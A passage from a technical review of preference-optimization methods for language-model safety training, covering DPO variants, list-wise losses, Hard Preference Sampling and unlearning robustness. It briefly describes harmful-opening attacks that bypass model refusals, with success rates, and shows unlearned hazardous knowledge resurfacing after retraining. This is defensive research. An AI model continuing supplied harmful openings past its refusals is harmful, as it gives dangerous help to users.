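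Two details of these comparisons favour the new method. It was trained on 150 XSTest prompts and tested for over-refusal on the other 100, so familiarity with such prompts partly explains why it over-refused less than W-DOOR. The preference pairs were a random sample from PKU-SafeRLHF, where Kumar and colleagues found that most preferred responses were unsafe. If that was also true of the sample, plain DPO was trained to prefer many unsafe responses, and pairs with safer preferred responses might narrow the gap between it and the new method.

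### Reaching past the opening words

Harmful openings can get past refusals because safety training tends to change the start of a response more than the rest. A model may learn to begin with an apology without learning what to do once it has started a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while SFT with harmful openings affected the response more evenly.

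Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the problem to how language models learn in general, which would mean that replacing DPO's loss is not enough. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because the computation leading to them is shorter and because they influence every later prediction, whereas a late token contributes little beyond its own term in the loss. They conclude that safety training leaves later positions incompletely trained.

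One study looks for unfinished training in "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the model gave a higher probability before safety training than after it. At the start of a response, there were about 45 of these per generation step in harmful contexts and about 30 in harmless ones. Later in the response, there were about 35 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

This evidence is hard to interpret. A token counts as base-favored when safety training has lowered its probability, which could equally mean that the training worked. Because probabilities add up to one, any change to a model's token probabilities must lower some of them. The analysis also compared a Llama-3.1 without safety training to a safety-trained Llama-3, so some differences may come from the different versions.

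The remedy is easier to assess. It penalises high scores for the 100 most base-favored tokens in harmful contexts, and trains the model to imitate a "teacher" whose token scores are

$$s_{\mathrm{teacher}}=1.2\,s_{\mathrm{aligned}}-0.2\,s_{\mathrm{base}}$$

The teacher goes 20% further in the direction that safety training had taken. After this training, the success rate of harmful openings fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. General test scores barely changed.

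On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of training on refusals that follow harmful openings, as in the first part of DOOR. This reduced the attack's success rate from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their own method did only slightly better, reducing it to 0.5%, and the two were equally robust to later fine-tuning on harmless data.

Kumar and colleagues' measurements suggest that ordinary DPO also affects tokens beyond the opening of a response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe response, DPO lowered each token's log-probability by 3.3 on average, making it about 27 times less likely. Staged-Competence lowered it by 9.0. Despite DPO's reduction, the models remained vulnerable to many supplied openings.

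Attack success rates from different papers should not be ranked against each other. Bach and colleagues measured 47.5% on Llama-3.1-8B with four-token openings and 90.1% with full-length ones, so the length of the opening alone can nearly double the result.

### Removed or only hidden

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the harmful answers in the training data became less likely, and the models complied less often under attack. The researchers describe the NPO part of DOOR as "targeted unlearning of harmful knowledge", but they did not test whether the models still knew the dangerous facts or whether further training would bring the harmful answers back. NPO also stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer is unlikely, whether or not the model still has the knowledge behind it.

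In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge returns after other unlearning methods. They argue that a model can meet an unlearning objective by building new suppressors on top of intact knowledge, which resurfaces when later training disturbs the suppressors.

Their method, FDCU, tries to prevent this by restricting which parameters can change. For each parameter $\theta_i$, it estimates the contribution to a harmful answer $y$ as

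$$A_i=\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

A positive value means that the parameter promotes the answer. If the value is zero or negative, changing the parameter could create a suppressor, so FDCU reduces its update. It also reduces updates to parameters that matter for harmless text. The two restrictions multiply the ordinary unlearning step $g_i$:

$$\Delta\theta_i\propto\frac{1}{1+50f_i}\cdot\frac{1}{1+20h_i}\cdot g_i$$

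Here $f_i$ measures the parameter's importance for harmless text, and $h_i$ is 1 if the parameter's contribution to the harmful answer is zero or negative. Li and colleagues call the second restriction a strict prohibition, but with these settings a potential suppressor still receives about 5% of its normal update.

They then retrained the models on part of the material they had tried to erase. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after this retraining. The first two columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where lower is better. The last column gives refusals of harmful prompts under attack in a separate experiment. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) is a rival method designed to avoid disturbing knowledge shared with harmless tasks.

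| Method | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% to 52.4% | 35.4% to 59.6% | 86.9% to 78.6% |
| CIR | 32.4% to 33.4% | 27.9% to 27.1% | 93.0% to 91.5% |
| FDCU | 31.9% to 32.5% | 27.3% to 27.4% | 93.9% to 91.7% |

Much of the knowledge evidently survived gradient ascent, since a small part of the original material was enough to bring it back. FDCU and CIR both held up far better. They nearly tied on the knowledge questions, which is not surprising because FDCU used CIR's loss there and added its own restrictions. Those restrictions did matter in the refusal experiment, which started from gradient ascent. On Qwen2.5-3B, retraining lowered refusals from 91.0% to 88.6% with the full method and from 90.5% to 81.2% without the limit on suppressors.

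These results suggest that a model can lose harmful knowledge in a way that is harder to reverse, but they don't show that the knowledge is completely gone. The retraining was light, making three passes over the data and changing only a small set of added parameters. Li and colleagues did not include DPO, NPO or DOOR in the comparison. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but stops sooner, so there is no reason to assume DOOR would survive retraining better.

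## Whether dispreferred responses are used too little or too much

Zou and colleagues argue that direct methods use dispreferred responses inefficiently. Their argument contains two complaints, and other researchers have added two more. Each complaint points to a different remedy.

| Claim | What a developer should do if it is true |
|---|---|
| The loss ignores responses outside the pair | Train on more dispreferred responses per prompt |
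| Dispreferred responses of unequal value get equal weight | Give more weight to the informative ones |
| The dispreferred response dominates the update and crowds out learning from the preferred one | Weaken the dispreferred term |
| Better dispreferred responses would add little | Spend the effort on preferred responses |

The top two claims, from Zou and colleagues, imply that training makes too little use of dispreferred responses. The bottom two imply that these responses already have too much influence, or that improving them is wasted effort. If the bottom two claims are true, adding more dispreferred responses or choosing them carefully may not help much.

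### How fast the two probabilities change

Let $p$ be the probability of the preferred response and $q$ that of the dispreferred one, with $p_0$ and $q_0$ for their values under the reference model. The DPO loss for a pair is then

$$L=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_0\,q}{q_0\,p}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=-\frac{\beta w}{p},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}=\frac{\beta w}{q}$$

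where $w$ is the pair's weight in the gradient. The slope in $q$ is larger than the slope in $p$ by the factor $p/q$. With $p=0.2$ and $q=0.01$, the factor is 20.

The purely theoretical paper *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) concludes from such slopes that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. The model would then learn what to avoid but struggle to learn what to say. The paper measures both probabilities relative to the reference model and claims that the slope is always steeper for the dispreferred response. However, the two slopes are equal at the start of training, and the dispreferred response has the steeper one only once the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

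In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) used the plain probabilities and found that as $q$ approaches zero, the slope in $q$ grows without bound and the slope in $p$ shrinks to zero. The table shows this for $\beta=0.1$ when both responses start with probability 0.2 and only the dispreferred response's probability changes.

| $q$ | Size of slope in $p$ | Size of slope in $q$ | Size of slope in either log-probability |
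|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.043 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 319 | 0.032 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.05 | about 100 million | 0.011 |

The last column shows why the factor of 20 is misleading. A slope in $q$ measures how much the loss would change if training could adjust $q$ directly, but training adjusts parameters, which determine the scores that the model turns into probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the loss has equally steep slopes for both responses.

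Suppose each response has its own score, and one step raises the preferred score and lowers the dispreferred score by the same small amount $c$. With $p=0.2$ and $q=0.01$, the preferred response's log-probability rises by $0.81c$ and the dispreferred response's falls by $1.19c$. The dispreferred response's probability therefore changes about 1.5 times as fast in relative terms, not 20 times. In absolute terms, the preferred response's probability changes nearly 14 times as much because it started out higher. Yan and colleagues concede in an appendix that the gradients for single tokens are on the same scale, but argue that the imbalance still matters over whole responses.

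A weaker version of the claim still holds. The update on a pair can shrink toward zero when only the dispreferred response's probability has changed much, as Zhao and colleagues argued about refusals.

### What the 3D-Properties tests found

Yan and colleagues named their theory after three effects they expect from DPO: the probability of dispreferred responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the data.

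All three effects appeared in a toy model, a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were dispreferred, and two never appeared in the training pairs. At first the preferred responses became more likely, as intended. Later, when the dispreferred responses had almost vanished, the preferred ones lost probability to the two unseen responses. The effects were mildest when preferred and dispreferred responses both started out fairly likely, which imitates training on a model's own output. Yan and colleagues say that the toy model amplifies the effects because it trained on the same few pairs for 500 passes, whereas language models usually train on each pair once.

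The tests on real language models are harder to reconcile with the theory. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. The preferred and dispreferred responses came either from Baichuan2 itself or from other sources. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The middle columns show the change in average log-probability per token, and the last shows the share of test problems where both the answer and the working were fully correct.

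| Preferred responses | Dispreferred responses | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | | 6.0% |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% |

The probability of the dispreferred response changed more than that of the preferred one in every row. But the preferred responses lost probability only in the best-performing run, and in the other runs, the model did worse the more they gained. Yan and colleagues emphasise instead that the dispreferred responses lost probability most slowly in the best run. That fits their theory, but among the other three runs, a slower fall went with a lower score. The source of the responses seems to matter more than how far either probability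 moves. The larger, 33-billion-parameter model improved in all four settings. When dataset solutions were paired with its own responses, the preferred response gained about twice as much per token as the dispreferred one lost.

Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their loss has equal slopes for the two responses. But they compute those slopes with respect to rewards, and DPO's slopes with respect to its implicit rewards are also equal. The contrast comes from using different variables for the two methods. Reward-model training was steadier than DPO in their experiments, but some other difference must explain that.

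Their remedy, Flex-DPO, gives the two responses separate coefficients:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta^{+}\log\frac{p}{p_0}-\beta^{-}\log\frac{q}{q_0}\right)$$

With $\beta^+=0.1$ and $\beta^-=0.08$, the larger model fully solved 30.1% of the problems, compared with 29.9% for ordinary DPO, a difference of about four problems in 2,000. On a second mathematics test, it scored 81.2% compared with 80.2%. Lowering $\beta^-$ further on a poetry task made the results worse. If the dispreferred response were crowding out the preferred one, weakening its influence by a fifth should probably have helped more.

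### Putting a limit on the dispreferred term

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, go further and limit how much the dispreferred response can contribute to the loss. Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces $q$ with a mixture of its current value and its value under the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p}{p_0}-\beta\log\frac{\lambda q+(1-\lambda)q_0}{q_0}\right)$$

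Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary DPO. The mixture never falls below $(1-\lambda)q_0$, however small $q$ becomes. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the dispreferred response can add at most 0.07 to the margin, which would lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from the preferred response.

The limit also restricts how far the preferred response's probability can fall. If the loss for a pair never rises during training, $p/p_0$ stays at least as large as the mixture divided by $q_0$, a ratio that is never below $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability. Cho and colleagues prove this bound and show that the loss for a single pair is lowest when $p=1$ and $q=0$.

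The limit has a drawback for harmful content. The table repeats three pairs of changes in log-probability from earlier, which ordinary DPO treats as equally good, and adds the loss for each under Bounded DPO with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | DPO loss | Bounded DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −15 | 0.127 | 0.448 |
| −5 | −25 | 0.127 | 0.931 |
| +25 | +5 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

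Bounded DPO strongly discourages the second case, in which the preferred response has lost probability, but it gives its lowest loss to the third, in which the dispreferred response has become more likely. The push against the dispreferred response also starts at half the strength of the push for the preferred one. Once the dispreferred response is ten times less likely than at the start, the push against it is 9% as strong as the push for the preferred one. This hardly matters for a clumsy answer, but a developer might want to keep pushing against a dangerous one for longer. NPO's push also fades, but at $\beta=0.1$ it would still have about 89% of its starting strength at that point.

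Bounded DPO did somewhat better than competing methods in tests of general ability. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as length limits. They also trained the smaller model on reasoning data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters |
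|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The gains over DPO are 1.5 to 2.5 points, but each setting was run only once, so chance could account for part of them. In a separate test with 100 passes over a small sample of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses, while Bounded DPO raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the dispreferred response and stayed close to the reference model. Cho and colleagues did not test whether their models refused harmful requests.

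### Varying the quality of each response

Even if the dispreferred response doesn't dominate, choosing it more carefully might still add little. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue this from a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Suppose that for a given prompt, preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and dispreferred ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$. The best model is then

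$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training makes a response more likely if it is more common among preferred responses than among dispreferred ones. Pan and colleagues point out that two sets of dispreferred responses can differ greatly in quality and still produce nearly the same model if they differ only where preferred responses are rare.

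They also conclude that a model can't be expected to become much better than its preferred responses, but this isn't true in general. It holds in the special case they use to illustrate it, where $\beta=1$ and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, because the formula then reduces to $\pi_w$. But suppose good answers make up 60% of the preferred responses, 40% of the dispreferred ones and half of the reference model's output. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratios to the tenth power, and the ideal model gives a good answer 99.97% of the time.

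Pan and colleagues study training in which the preferred responses are fixed and the dispreferred ones are continually sampled from the model being trained. They show that for small $\beta$, this is almost the same as SFT on the preferred responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because lowering the probability of the model's own random samples with equal force has no effect on average, since likely responses are sampled more often but unlikely ones have larger gradients. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this training scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same preferred responses.

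In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on different combinations of these responses. The table shows the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
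|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Changing the preferred response shifted AlpacaEval 2 results by up to 10.7 points, while changing the dispreferred response shifted them by at most 2.9. Neither change had much effect on GSM8K.

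Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the dispreferred response, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were held constant.

A third experiment suggests that dispreferred responses matter in a way that a quality score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues mixed dispreferred responses written by the model itself into the training data. When the preferred responses were good, a share of just 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than any change in dispreferred quality produced, though the TruthfulQA score fell slightly. The AlpacaEval 2 gain was only 1.9 points when the preferred responses were poor. Pan and colleagues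 read this as further evidence that preferred responses matter, but it also shows that a small change in the dispreferred ones can have a sizeable effect.

### When two weak answers improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred responses need not be especially good. Geng and colleagues started from the same model as Pan and colleagues, but took the preferred responses from a small model and the dispreferred ones from an even smaller model, without a judge to compare them. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks. The last row uses the original Tülu 3 data, for which much stronger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o rated them.

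| Source of preferred responses (own average) | Source of dispreferred responses (own average) | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before DPO) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The pairs from the two small Qwen models worked as well as the expensive data. Pairs helped even when the preferred responses came from a model that scored 11 points lower than the one being trained. In another test, SFT on preferred responses from weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

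A deliberately trivial experiment by Geng and colleagues shows most clearly what the dispreferred response contributes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. When they instead used DPO to make the model prefer three sections over two, it wrote 81. When they reversed the preference, it wrote 1.1, and when both responses had three sections, it wrote 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the responses and went far beyond either example. Pan and colleagues' formula predicts this for small $\beta$, despite their view that the preferred responses set a ceiling.

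Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. They represent the student, a stronger teacher and a weaker teacher as directions in space, and measure each one's skill by the cosine of its angle to the correct direction: $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the teachers. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. This improves the student if

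$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. If the student's skill is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.3 and 0.1, the left side is 0.072 and training helps as long as $N$ is below 0.09. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $N$ is usually close to zero. Both teachers can be much worse than the student, but the weaker one is indispensable, because subtracting its direction is what leaves a useful signal.

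To find out how large the quality gap has to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses were as good as those of the model being trained, improving them further made little difference. A large gap in model size did not guarantee better results. Preferring a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse and lowered the probability of both responses. Geng and colleagues suspect the model got worse because both responses were better than its own, yet training made it less likely to produce either.

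These findings conflict less with those of Pan and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both groups found that making a dispreferred response worse adds little once it is clearly worse than the preferred one. In Pan and colleagues' results, training on the two poorest responses to each UltraFeedback prompt doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, which fits the idea that the contrast itself is useful. The two groups disagree over whether preferred responses better than the model's own bring further gains. Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Pan and colleagues rely mostly on AlpacaEval 2, where quality made the largest difference, while Geng and colleagues average the results of 11 tests, including AlpacaEval 2.

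*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) takes a position between the two. It agrees with Pan and colleagues that DPO needs good preferred responses, but adds that pairs with very poor dispreferred responses are too easy for the model to learn much from.

### Whether this applies to safety data

In general instruction data, a dispreferred response is usually a worse answer, and a model that occasionally writes something similar does little damage, but in safety data it is an example of what the model must not say. Pan and colleagues' argument is weaker for safety data because it allows dispreferred responses to vary freely wherever preferred ones are rare, and that region contains the harmful answers.

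Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared the two kinds of data directly. They trained models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on responses to 10,000 prompts, from UltraFeedback for general ability and from PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. The source of the responses greatly affected safety but hardly affected general test results, where each model's average scores differed by at most two points. They measured safety with 100 responses to jailbreak prompts, counting an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the highest of five harmfulness ratings.

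| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own responses | Worst of the model's own responses | Lowest |
| Best from a pool of several models | Worst from the same pool | Intermediate |
| GPT-4o, a larger model or the original dataset | The model's own response | Highest |

Using GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones did not produce some of the safest models, despite the quality of those responses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to obvious differences in style between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own, which a simple classifier could easily tell apart. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and the model had apparently learned to recognise a writing style instead of what made a response safe. The dispreferred responses would then have been too easy to distinguish, whatever their quality.

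The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dispreferred response, because the sources of both responses changed together. A simpler explanation could also account for part of the result. In the direct pairings, the model's own response was always the dispreferred one, whether or not it was harmful. The models had already been through SFT on safety data, so some of those responses were probably refusals, and DPO would then have trained the models away from them. Letting a reward model pick both responses reduces that risk, and the two methods that did so were safer.

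Developers of other models have had similar experiences with preferred responses that their model didn't write. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when instructed to refuse. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too much and forget other abilities, while training on its own refusals had neither effect. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues more generally that if the preferred responses are unnatural for the model, DPO teaches refusal as a narrow habit. For safety, then, a good preferred response seems to be both safe and close to what the model would write anyway, which a general quality score doesn't measure.

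The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method for building safety pairs that takes account of several of these findings. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and a judge rates their safety from 1 to 5. The highest-rated response becomes the preferred one only if it scores above 3, and the dispreferred one must score at least a point lower. The developers also drop pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The minimum score excludes pairs without a safe answer, and the minimum gap excludes pairs of equally safe refusals, the kind that made models comply more often in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

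Using a model's own responses is not always enough. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Portuguese-language model from complying with harmful requests. All three failed, including at least one that used the model's own responses. DPO can reach a good margin and accuracy on the training pairs even in such cases. The paper attributes the failures to a small dataset and the model's strong existing tendency to comply.

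*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts how strongly safety training pushes on the preferred and dispreferred responses, and reports better safety than ordinary DPO on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. When the setting that controls this adjustment was too low, the model did not suppress unsafe responses enough. So correcting the balance can help, but this doesn't show that the push on the dispreferred response was too strong to begin with.

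The closest thing to a controlled test of dispreferred responses in safety uses models that classify requests rather than answer them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains a model to describe the intent behind a request in order to judge whether the request is safe. It compares four versions of DPO that differ only in their dispreferred descriptions. One version used descriptions that led to the wrong safety label, and another used descriptions that led to the right label but misrepresented what the user wanted. On average across five safety benchmarks, each of these did better than the two versions that used both kinds, either mixed together or one after the other. So a wider range of dispreferred examples didn't help, even though each kind was useful alone.

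## Training on many dispreferred responses

A language model can write many answers to the same prompt, and a reward model can score them all. Developers who train with DPO usually keep only two, often the best and the worst. With 100 answers, that uses one of 4,950 possible comparisons. Zou and colleagues propose Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), one of several methods that try to learn from the other answers as well.

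### What a single pair leaves out

Training on only a pair of answers discards the order of the rest. It also discards the size of the differences in quality, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO*. Full rankings have this second fault too. Suppose three answers to one prompt have quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, while three answers to another have 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order treats both lists identically, although the second is nearly a three-way tie.

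In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a pair of responses as an extreme case of a list. The target probability is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the dispreferred one, whether the rater's preference was slight or strong, and other good answers to the prompt have no influence. Their method trains on graded target probabilities for the whole list. Averaged over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, it beat DPO by 1.0 to 4.8 points, depending on the model. The method also mixes several quality criteria, so the gain may not come from the lists alone. None of the six tests measures harmful output.

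Developers can use the Bradley-Terry formula without discarding answers by forming every possible pair from a list and applying the DPO loss to each. Liu and colleagues did this in their experiments, and DPO improved when the lists had more than two answers. Part of the information loss that Zou and colleagues blame on pairwise methods therefore comes from how developers prepare the data.

### Losses for whole lists

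*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, an early method for longer lists of answers. The paper starts with a loss that contrasts the best answer with all the others, then rejects it because it ignores the order of those others. PRO instead repeats the contrast down the list, comparing each answer with those ranked below it, which gives the Plackett-Luce loss. Unlike the ranking version of DPO, it uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, with no reference model. PRO also adds an SFT term on the best answer.

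Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, first with the original two answers per prompt and then with a third answer added from another model. The table shows how a separate reward model scored the trained models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training answers | DPO, all prompts | PRO, all prompts | DPO, harmlessness prompts | PRO, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two | 52.8 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
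| With one from Alpaca | 59.3 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 62.6 |
| With one from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

Adding a third answer helped both methods overall, and the source of that answer mattered more than the choice of loss. PRO outperformed DPO when the third answer came from ChatGPT, but not when it came from Alpaca. PRO's lead with ChatGPT's answers could come partly from imitation, since the weight of its SFT term rises from 0.05 with two answers to 0.2 with three.

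Liu and colleagues wanted a loss that also uses the size of the quality differences. Their preferred version, LiPO-λ, applies the DPO loss to every pair in the list and multiplies each by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi$ is an answer's quality label and $\tau$ is its current rank by implicit reward. A pair gets more weight if its labels are far apart and if it affects the top of the ranking.

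The two lists from earlier show the effect. If the model already ranks the answers correctly, the weights are as follows.

| Labels | Best against middle | Best against worst | Middle against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.706 | 0.077 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The near-tie has about one-fiftieth of the influence. In the list with clear differences, LiPO-λ pushes the middle answer down about four times as strongly as it pushes it up, as long as the implicit rewards are still nearly equal. If the middle answer is harmful, LiPO-λ can therefore use the whole ranking without giving that answer the initial net upward push it gets from the Plackett-Luce loss.

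In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on eight answers per prompt. On the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, a judge model preferred LiPO-λ's output to the dataset's preferred response 47.9% of the time, compared with 44.8% for DPO on all pairs and 43.3% for the Plackett-Luce loss. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the lead over DPO shrank to one percentage point. LiPO-λ was the only method that kept improving reliably as the number of answers per prompt grew. The comparison didn't use the harmlessness half, so these results don't show how any of the losses handles dangerous answers.

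### Several negatives at once

Multi-negative DPO keeps the contrast that Song and colleagues rejected. For $N$ dispreferred responses, its loss is the first term of the Plackett-Luce loss:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\hat r_i}}$$

With $N=1$, this is ordinary DPO. The push against each dispreferred response is proportional to $e^{\hat r_i}$, so it is strongest for the responses to which the model currently assigns the highest implicit reward. If two dispreferred responses have implicit rewards of 1 and −1, the push against the first is 7.4 times as strong.

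Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, used a version of this loss for models that answer questions about images. They held the text answer fixed and trained the model to find it more likely with the correct image than with three wrong ones. They favoured wrong images that differed from the correct image in informative ways and from one another. Training with images selected this way improved LLaVA-1.5-7B by an average of 30.1%, compared with 22.2% for random wrong images and 21.1% for standard DPO, which used text preferences and no wrong images.

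Using three random negatives added about one point, and choosing them well added eight. The tests covered hallucination and visual reasoning, so these results don't apply to harmful text, but they suggest that the choice of negatives may matter more than their number.

The evidence on this kind of loss for text is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested a version with graded labels, and it won only 28.9% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, far behind DPO. One likely reason is that their targets were very flat, since even the best of the eight answers per prompt had a target probability below 1/4. Sun and colleagues used the same general form with their own graded targets and did better than DPO. Neither study tested the sharp contrast between one good answer and the rest that HPS starts from.

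### How Hard Preference Sampling works

Zou and colleagues presented HPS at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. For a prompt with $n$ answers, the first of which is preferred, HPS starts from the multi-negative loss with $N=n-1$. They object that this loss treats all dispreferred responses equally. That isn't quite true of the gradient, because how strongly it pushes down each response already depends on that response's implicit reward. HPS adds scores from an outside reward model.

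If $s_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$, HPS gives each dispreferred answer the weight

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\gamma s_i}}{\sum_{j=2}^{n}e^{\gamma s_j}}$$

and the loss becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{HPS}}=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1}+(n-1)\sum_{i=2}^{n}q_i\,e^{\hat r_i}}$$

With $\gamma=0$, all the weights are equal and the loss is the same as before. A large positive $\gamma$ concentrates the weight on hard dispreferred responses, whose scores are closest to that of the preferred response. The idea comes from image recognition and related fields, where models often learn more from near-misses than from obvious errors. Zou and colleagues expect that a model that can tell the best answer from a close rival will also reject worse answers.

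Processing all $n$ answers at every step would be slow, so HPS draws one dispreferred answer per prompt, with probability $q_i$. Training in the experiments made two passes over the data, so each prompt contributed at most two of its dispreferred answers, however many it had. Each HPS step is therefore pairwise, like the methods that Zou and colleagues criticise.

### Which answers count as hard

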